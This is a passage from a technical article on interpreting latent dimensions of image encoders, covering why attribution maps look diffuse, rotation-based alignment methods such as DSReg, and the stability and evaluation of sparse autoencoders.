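| v | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The background disappears from the map for a, leaving only the object. The pure a and the mixed v, which tied before, now differ. But g has the most diffuse covariance map of all, because illumination affects every pixel. This test can therefore identify subtracted context, but it can't identify mixing by itself.

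For these two encoders, the covariance map equals the pixel changes that each dimension causes through a decoder. It therefore measures something different from a gradient map. Computing it doesn't require a decoder, so it is useful for a JEPA.

If the outputs are correlated, plain covariances are misleading. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two objects' brightnesses, the second object would also score 0.6 in the covariance map for a. Multiplying by Σ_z⁻¹ removes this spurious score.

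A deep encoder has no single set of weights, so Gjølbye and colleagues apply the idea locally, in a method they call PatternLocal:

1. Approximate the model around one image with a linear function, for example from its gradient.
2. Compute that function's output for the other images in the data set.
3. Regress the pixels on this output, with more weight on images that resemble the first.

Their example has inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The gradient with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so x₃ gets a nonzero score in almost every case, although it contains only the disturbance d. The regression gives it a score of zero.

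PatternLocal was tested on 64 by 64 images of block shapes in smoothed noise, where background pixels act as suppressors. On nonlinear tasks, it gave false scores to fewer of these pixels than other methods did. The models it explained were classifiers, not encoders. The method needs enough images similar to the one being explained, and it works on groups of pixels to keep the regression manageable. When an object's position varies between images, covariances over the whole data set would be diffuse for that reason alone, so the local weighting matters.

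### The dimension is inactive

The leftover scores of an inactive VAE dimension usually cover the whole image, and they look like a real map if each panel has its own colour scale.

Inactive dimensions are common. In a ten-dimensional encoder for handwritten digits, Klein and colleagues found two dimensions that controlled nothing. In a version of the data where each digit always had the same colour, one dimension encoded both digit and colour, two others captured slight differences between digits, and the remaining seven were largely inactive. If each of that encoder's ten maps had its own colour scale, most would show small residual effects amplified by the scaling.

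In their appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a six-dimensional dSprites model whose sixth dimension appeared to be inactive, and they note that this lowered the entropy. The result is easy to misread because they calculate entropy for one pixel over the dimensions, whereas this section calculates it for one dimension over the pixels. If five dimensions respond equally to a pixel and the sixth barely responds, the pixel's entropy falls from ln 6 ≈ 1.79 to about ln 5 ≈ 1.61, but the sixth dimension's own map could still be as diffuse as any other. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that the sixth dimension might even highlight the same parts of the image as the active dimensions, only much more faintly.

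Inactive dimensions can be detected without a map. According to *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026), the most widely used test comes from Burda and colleagues, who count a dimension as active if the variance of its mean across the data exceeds 0.01. In their models, the variances fell into two widely separated groups, and removing the inactive dimensions changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06 nats.

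However, the threshold doesn't adapt to the scale of the latent space. If an encoder without a KL term multiplied all its outputs by 0.05, the variance of a dimension would drop from 1 to 0.0025, and the dimension would count as inactive without losing any information. A safer test for such encoders is to replace the dimension with its average and see whether the training loss or a probe gets worse.

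In a VAE, two further signs of an inactive dimension are a KL term near zero and a standard deviation near 1. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the latter as a more reliable early sign than a mean near 0. Near the inactive state, the KL term has a slope of about 2(σ_j − 1) in the standard deviation and μ_j in the mean, so it corrects a small deviation in σ_j twice as fast as an equal one in μ_j.

### The gradient is noisy

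Even an active dimension with a compact map can look diffuse if its gradient contains noise, because background pixels can far outnumber object pixels. Suppose that an object covers 100 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, each with a score of 1, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every pixel. The other 3,996 pixels then have an average absolute score of about 0.08, which adds up to about 319, compared with about 100 for the object. About three quarters of the map's total absolute score therefore lies outside the object.

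Researchers have long disagreed about what causes the noise in saliency maps. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three earlier explanations: the noise faithfully describes what the network does, the gradient jumps because networks consist of piecewise linear parts, or important features have small gradients because the output has levelled off. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues combine the first two in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), writing that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes do rely on individual pixels.

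Part of the noise comes from layers that shrink the image. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a 2 by 2 filter that moves over a uniform 16 by 16 image in steps of two pixels. The filter's weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the output is the sum of the results. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 elsewhere. Since the image is uniform, this pattern comes entirely from the filter and its step size.

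*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel et al., 2023) found the same kind of effect in large image classifiers. Gradient-based maps contained more fine-grained variation than maps from methods such as occlusion, which use only the network's output. In a ResNet50, the variation jumped at each max-pooling layer. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so only that value's position receives any gradient during backpropagation. Replacing max-pooling with averaging greatly reduced the variation. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture can produce the pattern without any learning.

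They also checked whether the fine detail matters to the network's output. A gradient should predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. After they filtered out the fine detail, the gradient predicted these changes almost as well as before, and better than a gradient of zero, a shuffled gradient or random numbers. This is good evidence that most of the fine detail in those classifiers' gradients matters little to their output. This is less certain for other networks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model.

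Some isolated high scores may be real. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared digit encoders trained for different tasks. The one trained to remove noise seemed to focus on small connected areas, and the one trained to classify seemed to focus on a few isolated pixels. The encoders had the same architecture, so the difference must come from training.

Two tests are practical:

- **Average over noisy copies with SmoothGrad.** *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies. In the example above, if the noise in different copies is independent and the object's scores stay the same, the share of the weight outside the object falls from 76% to about 31%. A global factor's map would stay broad.
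- **Look at the signs.** In a real region, neighbouring pixels tend to have the same sign, and in random noise they agree about half the time. Klein and colleagues switched to absolute values for their medical images because the positive and negative scores of expected gradients seemed randomly distributed. That made the maps easier to look at, but it also hid evidence that they were noisy.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by explaining a substitute for the network, which makes the maps less faithful to the network itself. If smoothing makes a diffuse map compact, that is a reason to suspect the original was noisy, but the smoothed map isn't proof of which pixels the encoder uses.

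### The architecture spreads information over positions

In a convolutional encoder, each layer combines neighbouring positions, so values in later layers depend on larger regions of the image. The dSprites encoder of Crabbé and van der Schaar has four layers with 4 by 4 filters that move in steps of two pixels. A value after the fourth layer can depend on a region 46 pixels wide, in an image 64 pixels wide. The next layers combine all these values, so every latent dimension can depend on every pixel. To make any dimension local, training would have to set many weights close to zero, which the loss does not require.

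A vision transformer combines information from different positions from the first layer on. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and uses attention to exchange information between all the tokens. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), a single output for the whole image usually comes from averaging the final tokens or from an extra token that collects information from the others.

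If a latent dimension is a weighted sum of the entries in the average of N tokens, its gradient is the same for every token and equals the weights divided by N. A gradient map at this layer is therefore flat for every dimension and every image. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches has 196 tokens, and each accounts for 1/196 of the total gradient. Methods that multiply the gradient by the token's values show differences between tokens, but these depend on what each token contains at that layer, which may have come from elsewhere in the image.

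*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes how tokens for nearly uniform patches can end up with information about the whole image instead of their own patch, which makes the network harder to explain. A patch of empty sky may therefore have a high score because the network stores information about the whole image there. The standard remedy, from Darcet and colleagues, is to add tokens called registers to hold this information, but the 2026 paper notes that registers may not be enough for larger models.

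To test for this, one can change the pixels instead of the late layers, by replacing the sky patch with a different piece of sky and encoding the image again. If the latent dimension hardly changes, the high score reflected storage.

### Localised and diffuse maps in diffusion autoencoders

Rasal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of diffuse maps with disentanglement, using autoencoders with a diffusion model as the decoder. They trained a small version 25 times on Shapes3D, changing only the random seeds. The runs ended with similar image quality but different disentanglement scores, and a clustering method divided them into two groups. In 12 runs, called the disentanglement regime, image quality and disentanglement improved gradually together. In the other 13, called the reconstruction regime, image quality improved first and disentanglement ended up lower.

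The cross-attention maps show where the decoder uses each latent dimension. Several were localised and matched the true factors in the disentanglement regime, but the maps were more diffuse and matched the factors less consistently in the reconstruction regime.

This supports a link between diffuse maps and poor disentanglement, but the evidence is a figure with example models. The maps come from one layer with only 8 by 8 positions and were enlarged and smoothed for display. Rasal and colleagues don't report a measure of their spread. The split into two groups also depends on how long they trained the network that compresses images for the diffusion model. When they trained it for 150,000 steps instead of 30,000, the runs no longer split into two groups, though DCI disentanglement still varied widely, from 0.63 to 0.95.

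Their explanation also suggests a cause other than mixing. The decoder's skip connections pass fine detail around its central layers, so it may be able to reconstruct the image without relying much on the latent dimensions. With the same training schedule, removing these connections raised MIG from 0.30 to 0.55 and DCI disentanglement from 0.85 to 0.94, but made the reconstruction error about a hundred times larger. A diffuse cross-attention map could therefore mean that the decoder makes little use of that dimension, much as an inactive VAE dimension can have a diffuse map.

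There is no good reason to expect the same pattern in gradient maps, because they describe the encoder and not the decoder. Encoder A shows that the pixels a dimension changes can differ greatly from the pixels the encoder uses to compute it, even when every dimension is perfectly disentangled. The data set matters too. Many Shapes3D factors, such as floor colour, belong to one part of the scene, so separate factors tend to have separate regions. In a data set where lighting and camera pose varied, a better-disentangled model might well have more diffuse maps.

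The 25 encoders would make a good test. Someone could compute the gradient maps of each encoder's active dimensions, average the maps' entropies and compare that average with the encoder's disentanglement scores.

### What to check, and in which order

For a grid of diffuse maps, it makes sense to begin with the checks that are cheap and that could make the others unnecessary:

1. **Find the inactive dimensions.** For each dimension, compute the variance of its mean over the data and, in a VAE, its average KL term. Set aside any dimension that carries almost no information, and redraw the rest on one colour scale with their signs.
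2. **Check for noise.** Average the maps over noisy copies of the image and compare them with occlusion maps. If a map becomes compact in both, the original spread was probably noise.
3. **Check the architecture.** Compute the maps at the pixels if they came from a late layer, then repeat them for encoders with random weights. If the trained maps are no different, they are no evidence about what the dimensions learned.
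4. **Look for subtracted context.** Compute the covariance between each pixel and the dimension, using similar images if objects move. Areas with high gradient scores and almost no covariance are probably context that the encoder subtracts.
5. **Change one factor at a time.** If only one factor moves the dimension, it is pure, however diffuse its map. If several do, it is mixed. Without control over the factors, use traversals over the range that occurs in the data, and treat a change that looks like one factor as provisional.

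In the six-pixel example, step 4 removes the background from the maps for a and u, but only step 5 shows that a depends on one object and u on two. Step 5 is as necessary for compact maps as for diffuse ones, because v is mixed but has a fairly compact gradient map, and g is pure but has a covariance map that covers every pixel.

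## Methods that align dimensions with factors

Rotating encoder B's first two outputs by 45° turns it into encoder A, so mixed dimensions can sometimes be separated after training. Choosing the rotation is hard because often every rotation fits the images equally well and gives the same training loss. Methods for aligning dimensions with factors differ mainly in the extra information they use to choose the rotation.

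### Penalties on dependence between dimensions

The early methods used no extra information. FactorVAE and the TC-VAE, both from 2018, add a penalty on the total correlation to the VAE's loss:

TC = KL( q(z₁, …, z_d) ‖ q(z₁) · … · q(z_d) ).

Some VAEs are trained with a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the joint distribution of the latent dimensions is from the distribution they would have if they were independent. Encoder C, which outputs a + 0.8b, 0.8a + b and g, has a total correlation of about 1.5 nats, so the penalty raises its loss. Encoders A and B both have a total correlation of zero, so the penalty is the same for both. When VAEs trained this way find the factors, the most likely reason is the diagonal covariance of the encoder's noise.

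### Labels, pairs, time and interventions

If researchers have labels for the factors a, b and g on some of the images, they can align the latent dimensions with these factors directly by computing the rotation that brings the latent vectors closest to the labeled values. Finding this rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The method only works for factors that someone has labeled.

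Pairs of images that differ in one factor also work, even if nobody knows which factor it is. When the first object brightens by one unit, encoder B's first two outputs both rise by 0.71. Rotating these outputs until only one changes recovers a. The altered copies in contrastive training are a weaker kind of pair, because cropping and recolouring change several properties at once. Zheng and colleagues cite a result that such training separates the properties the alterations preserve from those they change, but doesn't separate the preserved properties from one another.

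Video can help identify factors that change at different rates. In the earlier LeJEPA example, the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b. The correlation between encoder B's u in one frame and v in the next is therefore (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, while the matching correlation between a and b in encoder A is zero. A method that requires these cross-correlations to be zero will select A. It can't distinguish the two encoders if both factors change at the same rate, as they do in the theorem about LeJEPA.

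An intervention can identify a factor without before-and-after pairs. If an experimenter collects a second set of images with factor a held at zero, the variance along one diagonal of encoder B's u-v plane disappears, and that diagonal is the direction of a.

Ordinary photo collections rarely come with any of this. But they do contain another clue, which is that different factors change different pixels.

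### DSReg: choosing the rotation with the sparsest footprints

DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization), developed by Zheng and colleagues, starts from an encoder such as LeJEPA's, whose outputs are ideally an unknown rotation of the true factors. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed and searches for the rotation of the outputs in which the dimensions affect the fewest pixels in total.

In the six-pixel example, the counts are:

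| Encoder | First output | Second output | Third output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (a, b, g) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| B (u, v, g) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Mixing a and b makes both outputs affect both objects, so the total rises even though the outputs' distribution stays the same.

The main condition, Structural Diversity, is that no two factors have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, which matters for factors such as illumination, whose footprint contains those of both objects. Earlier theories of this kind excluded such cases. The attention disentanglement loss of Liu and colleagues is also stricter in a way, because it penalises any overlap between two dimensions' maps.

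A second condition is that if a dimension combines two factors that both affect a pixel, their effects must not cancel at that pixel in every image.

DSReg has no decoder to supply the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent dimensions, so it estimates them from the data:

1. Whiten the latent vectors, which means transforming them linearly so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any linear mixing of the factors then reduces to a rotation, possibly with a reflection.
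2. Pick m images as anchors. For each one, find the k images with the most similar latent vectors.
3. Put the differences between the anchor and its neighbours in two matrices, ΔX for the pixels and ΔH for the latent vectors. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a small penalty λ on large coefficients, gives the local Jacobian B = ΔXᵀΔH(ΔHᵀΔH + λI)⁻¹. Each entry estimates how fast one pixel changes with one latent dimension near that anchor.
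4. Find the rotation R that minimises (1/m) · Σ ‖B_a Rᵀ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the rotated entries, averaged over the anchors.
5. Multiply every latent vector by R.

No step uses labels. The regression needs more neighbours than there are latent dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.5 times as many neighbours as dimensions. When there were too few, the search failed completely in large latent spaces.

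### Why the sparsest rotation recovers the factors

The theorem concerns the exact count of affected pixels. If the encoder's outputs are a rotation of the true factors and both conditions hold, every rotation with the lowest count recovers each factor in its own dimension, up to order and sign. The proof compares a mixed solution with an unmixed one:

1. Without cancellation, a dimension that mixes several factors affects every pixel in any of their footprints.
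2. A rotation matrix is invertible, so each mixed dimension can be matched with one of the factors it contains, without using any factor twice.
3. Replacing each mixed dimension with its matched factor can't raise the count, because a single footprint is never larger than a union that includes it.
4. The count could stay the same only if each union were no larger than the matched factor's footprint. Take the mixed factor with the smallest footprint. Any other factor in its dimension would have to fit inside that footprint, and so would have to have the same one. Structural Diversity rules this out, so the count must fall.

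The program minimises a sum of absolute values instead of the count, because gradient methods can't optimise a count directly. The two measures can disagree. For example, a fourth encoder for the six-pixel images has outputs (g − a − b)/√3, (2b + g − a)/√6 and (a + g)/√2. Every output is mixed, and the encoder's count is 12, clearly worse than encoder A's 10. But its sum of absolute values is 10.08, compared with 10 for A and 11.66 for B, so a small estimation error could make it look best.

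That sum is so low because of cancellation. The first output, (g − a − b)/√3, affects only the middle pair of pixels, because the objects' changes exactly offset the change in illumination on the outer pairs. This is possible because every pixel here is a linear function of the factors, which violates the second condition. Encoder A still has the lowest count, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, DSReg returned mixed dimensions when all pixels were exactly linear. Its MCC rose above 0.9 once a nonlinear part made up about 10% of each pixel's function.

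### When two footprints coincide

If two factors have the same footprint, every rotation of the pair gives the same count, so the criterion can't separate them. In simulations with such pairs, DSReg recovered the plane containing the two factors almost perfectly, but not the factors themselves.

This limit may matter more than it seems, because a footprint includes every pixel that the factor changes in any image. If an object can appear anywhere, its horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour may all have the whole image as their footprint. The local Jacobians still contain some information that could separate these factors, since moving an object changes its edges and recolouring it changes its interior, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

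### Results for DSReg

A rotation can't change linear R², so MCC is the score to compare:

| Test | R², before and after | MCC before | MCC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated factors, randomly rotated | 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Images with eight coloured parts of varying brightness | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Images with eight objects moving along separate lanes | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| Shapes3D with normally distributed factors | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 |

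The experiment in the first row uses no trained encoder, so it tests only the search for the rotation. Zheng and colleagues ran three older methods on the same rotated factors. PCA reached an MCC of 0.62, and Varimax and FastICA both reached 0.64, no better than a random rotation. All three use only the latent vectors, whose normal distribution is the same after any rotation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.90 and 1 to the sum of absolute values, which in some simulated worlds is lowest for a rotation that slightly mixes the factors.

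The other three rows use encoders trained on images. In the two tests with eight factors, DSReg nearly matched the Procrustes rotation computed from the labels, so no other rotation could have done much better. MCC is fairly trustworthy here because the factors are independent and each has one dimension. On Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement also rose from 0.30 to 0.90, and MIG rose from 0.07 to 0.42.

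The comparison with VAEs is less convincing. On Shapes3D, β-VAE and β-TCVAE had MCCs of only 0.27 and 0.28, but Zheng and colleagues fixed β at 4 without tuning it. On dSprites, they tried five values of β, and DSReg still did better than the best of them.

However, DSReg's MCC on dSprites was only about 0.60. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, whose linear R² was about 0.53. Overlap between the factors' footprints could also have contributed, since the position, size and orientation of a single shape affect many of the same pixels. In the two tests with eight factors, each factor had its own part of the image, which is the easiest case for DSReg.

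All these images are simulated or rendered, and Zheng and colleagues propose testing on physical robots next. It is unknown whether, for natural photographs, an encoder comes close to a rotation of the true factors and whether those factors have distinct footprints.

Successful alignment would not necessarily make attribution maps compact, since even encoder A's map for the first object includes the background.

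### Conditions that hold image by image

DSReg's theory requires the factors to be independent and normally distributed. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) makes neither assumption. It defines factors entirely by how they act on the image, so its results also apply when the factors are correlated.

The simplest condition for matching latent blocks to factors is that two factors never change the same pixel of the same image. Suppose that a learned decoder reproduces the images and its latent blocks also meet this condition. If no factor can be split into parts that change separate pixels in every image, each block matches one factor, up to an invertible transformation. A weaker condition lets the sets of pixels that two factors change overlap, as long as neither set contains the other, which allows for some shadows and reflections. This condition requires further assumptions,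 including that the learned decoder has no more non-zero derivatives than the process that generated the images.

These conditions and DSReg's cover different cases. Two objects that can each appear anywhere in the image but never overlap meet the first condition, because they occupy different pixels in each image. Over the whole data set, however, they affect the same set of pixels, so DSReg's theorem doesn't apply. The six-pixel example breaks both of these conditions, because illumination changes every pixel that either object changes, but DSReg's Structural Diversity condition allows this.

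Matthes and colleagues also treat a factor as a block that can have several dimensions. An object's position and colour would normally share a block because they affect the same pixels, and their theoretical guarantee does not cover individual dimensions within a block.

### A diffusion decoder

The VAE with a diffusion decoder from Lyo and colleagues uses no labels and no footprints. Instead, the encoder guides each stage of the denoising. If x_t is the noisy image at stage t, the decoder's estimate of the noise is

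(estimate without z) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log q(z | x_t),

where ᾱ_t is the share of the original image's variance left at that stage. The second term nudges the image towards one that the encoder would map to z. Lyo and colleagues credit the separation of factors partly to the encoder's diagonal noise.

In the disk test, the centre of the dartboard-like layout for brightness and position represents images in which the background is exactly as bright as the disk. The disk is then invisible, so images with the disk in different places are identical, and any encoder must give them the same latent vector. No dimension can therefore track position at that brightness. Because this failure comes from the data, a better choice of rotation would not fix it.

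### Sparse autoencoders as a change of dimensions

All the methods so far keep the number of dimensions or leave it to the encoder. But no rotation can separate features in superposition, which outnumber the dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead rewrites each latent vector z in terms of a longer list of directions, called a dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wz + b), ẑ = Vf + c,

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α · (f₁ + … + f_F).

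Here f has F entries, usually many more than z has, and each column of V is the direction that one entry adds to the reconstruction. The last term is a penalty that makes most entries of f zero for any input. The columns of V need a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging V. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.

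The extra information is the assumption that few features are present at once. Suppose the objects in the six-pixel example are usually absent, and one image contains only the first, with a = 1. The absolute values of its coordinates sum to 1 along the directions of a and b, but to 1.41 along u and v, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the true directions. If a and b are normally distributed, the average sum is about 1.60 for every rotation, so the penalty can't distinguish the true directions from any others.

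There are two kinds of picture for a single entry. An attribution map shows which pixels the entry depends on. While the entry is active, its gradient is

∂f_k/∂x_i = W_k1 · ∂z₁/∂x_i + … + W_kd · ∂z_d/∂x_i,

which is the map of a latent direction. While the entry is zero, the map is blank.

An activation map is more common. Many image encoders produce a latent vector for each patch of the image, and the SAE processes each vector separately, so the entry has one value per patch. The map shows where the entry is active but not which pixels made it active, because earlier layers have already mixed information across patches.

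In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) made such maps for a network that predicts fluid flow around a cylinder. Their SAE expanded the 128 latent dimensions at each point of the simulation's mesh to 1,024 entries. Three entries they selected were each active in a different part of the flow.

They also summed the strongest entries and checked how well the most active points matched the regions of strongest rotation in the fluid. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60 for the SAE, 0.49 for PCA and 0.55 for the length of the latent vector. The SAE's gain over vector length is small. Because the sum combines many entries, the result isn't evidence that single entries isolate single phenomena.

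### Evidence from vision encoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied CLIP and SigLIP, which train an image encoder and a text encoder together. It gives each unit a monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate the unit resemble one another according to a second image encoder. In a test of the score, 71 people made 1,000 comparisons between pairs of units. They agreed with the score 56% of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and every time when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This is good evidence that the score captures something people can see, but not that a unit corresponds to one of the factors that generated the images.

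An SAE entry can still be active across much of an image. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, trained SAEs on two models that process images and text, using photographs and chest X-rays. With a plain SAE, an entry was active on 31% to 96% of an image's patches, depending on the model and data set. TopK limits how many entries are active on one patch, but not how many patches activate one entry.

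Yao and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards activity in a few connected regions, and another that aligns regions with the phrases that describe them. The full method reduced the share to between 8% and 25%, which is what the training rewarded. Their comparison on one model and one set of photographs is more informative:

| Training | Share of patches | Semantic coherence | Match between region and words |
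|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.312 | 0.0139 | 0.048 |
| With the spatial term | 0.120 | 0.0049 | 0.012 |
| With phrase alignment | 0.359 | 0.0191 | 0.039 |
| Full method | 0.083 | 0.0214 | 0.084 |

The spatial term alone made the maps much more compact but the entries less meaningful by both measures. Phrase alignment alone raised coherence but made the maps slightly less compact. So for SAE entries too, more compact maps can come with less meaningful entries.

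### Different entries from different seeds

Most tests of whether SAE entries are real features of a network have been done on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that SAE entries scored higher on automated interpretability than several alternatives. In this test, one language model describes an entry, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the entry is active. Single dimensions of the residual stream, the main stream of vectors passed between layers, scored no better than random directions.

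Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed learn mostly different entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE's entries are a useful way to break up the latent space, but not a list of the features the network truly uses.

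In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at which entries fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted an entry as recurring if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an entry recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the difference between 30% and 75% doesn't show that SAEs have become more stable.

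Removing unstable entries harmed the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they are active. Unstable entries also tended to respond to surface features of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries of different runs still span similar subspaces. They attribute this to each run learning different axes within a shared region, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. But the effective dimension of that region was 59% to 65% of the whole latent space, so a fair amount of overlap would occur by chance.

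### Random networks and random entries

The randomisation test for attribution maps has a counterpart for SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that several common scores don't always distinguish them from SAEs on trained models. One possible reason is that text has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves, so an entry can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned.

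In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) kept the trained network but fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting known concepts from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the network's behaviour.

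On artificial data built with known features, three of four current SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The other results mean that a high interpretability score should be compared with a random SAE's score.

### Entries that respond to one concept but change several

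Changing an entry that responds to one concept may still affect other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The SAE entries had high DCI disentanglement, meaning that most predicted only one concept. Some of this may be because the score tends to rise when there are many more dimensions than factors. Completeness was low, and it generally took about ten entries to predict a concept as well as possible. Linear probes trained with labels usually identified the concepts much better than any SAE, which is a reason to use labels where they exist.

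Mueller and colleagues then picked the entry that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and measured the change in every concept at the model's last layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the unintended effects together were larger than the intended one. But the sum covers seven to nine other concept values, so a typical unintended effect was smaller than the intended one.

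When the researchers changed two entries at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the entries didn't interfere with one another. Instead, each entry affected several concepts by itself. One possible reason is that the entries that best detect a concept differ from those that control what the model does with it. The test covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, especially in image encoders. But it does show that a high disentanglement score doesn't guarantee separate control.

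## What a failure implies for claims of interpretability

Someone who sees a page of diffuse attribution maps may conclude that nobody can interpret the encoder. The argument goes like this:

1. The attribution maps of the latent dimensions are diffuse.
2. Therefore, the dimensions are mixed.
3. Therefore, the representation is not interpretable.

Even if Step 1 describes the maps accurately, its conclusion about the encoder can be wrong. Noisy gradients or a separate colour scale for each panel can make a map look diffuse when the dimension depends mainly on a few pixels.

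A diffuse map doesn't prove that a dimension is mixed, because pure dimensions can have diffuse maps too. The more common such maps are among pure dimensions, the weaker the evidence of mixing. Suppose that half of an encoder's dimensions are mixed, and that 90% of the mixed ones and 30% of the pure ones have diffuse maps. A diffuse map then raises the probability of mixing from 50% to 75%. If lighting and camera position vary in the data, perhaps 80% of the pure dimensions have diffuse maps, and the probability rises only to 53%. After their experiments with VAEs, Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that disentanglement might be the wrong approach for identifying a dimension's role from its map. They suggest constraining the maps during training.

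Whether step 3 follows from step 2 depends on what "interpretable" means. It can mean any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|
| The latent vector contains the factor | probes |
| One dimension responds to the factor and to nothing else | changing one factor at a time, disentanglement scores |
| The dimension's map is concentrated in one region | attribution maps |
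| A person can name the dimension | tests with people |

Finding that dimensions mix factors refutes only the claim that each dimension matches one factor. In encoder B, for example, a linear probe can still recover both objects' brightnesses, and a person could give u a name.

### When mixed dimensions cause trouble

Mixing matters when a person or a program acts on one dimension at a time. Someone who edits an image through encoder B by raising only u will brighten both objects. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about a controller that changes the lighting whenever it moves an object.

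In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) describe a robot controller that relies on its latent dimensions being disentangled. Each dimension has its own list of values learned in training. When something unfamiliar, such as a new lamp, appears in the robot's camera image, the controller replaces each latent value with a weighted average of that dimension's stored values, giving the closest ones the most weight. This pulls an out-of-range dimension back to familiar values and leaves the others almost unchanged. Batra and Sukhatme explain that the step needs no learned associations between dimensions because the representation is disentangled. They report better performance than other imitation-learning methods when the scene's appearance changes, but this overall gain is only indirect evidence that disentanglement helped.

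The six-pixel example shows how the repair fails with mixed dimensions. Suppose the stored values run from −2 to 2, and an image has a = 6, far out of range, and b = 1, within it. The repair changes Encoder A's outputs from 6 and 1 to 2 and 1, so only the first object changes. Encoder B's outputs are u = 4.95 and v = 3.54, and the program pulls both back to 2, which corresponds to a = 2.83 and b = 0. The first object is still too bright, and the second has changed from 1 to 0 although it was already in range.

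Monitoring has a similar problem. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) looks for shortcuts, which are properties that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason. A program finds the β-VAE dimensions that best predict the label, and a person inspects their traversals. In photographs of lemons sorted by quality, one dimension encoded the camera's zoom. With encoder B, a person inspecting u would see both objects brighten and couldn't tell which one predicts the label. An automatic alarm on u for a very bright first object would also miss an image with a = 3 and b = −3, because u is then zero.

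### Interpretable directions and subspaces

The program avoids these problems if it acts on the right direction. In encoder B, (u + v)/√2 equals the brightness of the first object, so a program can edit, repair or monitor that combination instead. So the reply to step 3 is that a representation can be interpretable even if its individual dimensions aren't, provided someone can find the directions.

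Some factors may need several latent dimensions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, consider one dimension per factor too restrictive for properties such as object category or rotation in three dimensions. They trained a VAE on recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques viewing pictures of objects. Single neurons responded to a mixture of rotation and category. They grouped the VAE's latent dimensions and penalized dependence between groups but not within them. When they shifted one group at a time and generated the corresponding images, different groups changed the object's pose, its category or details within the category. Training used labels for rotation and category, so the match between groups and these factors is partly by design.

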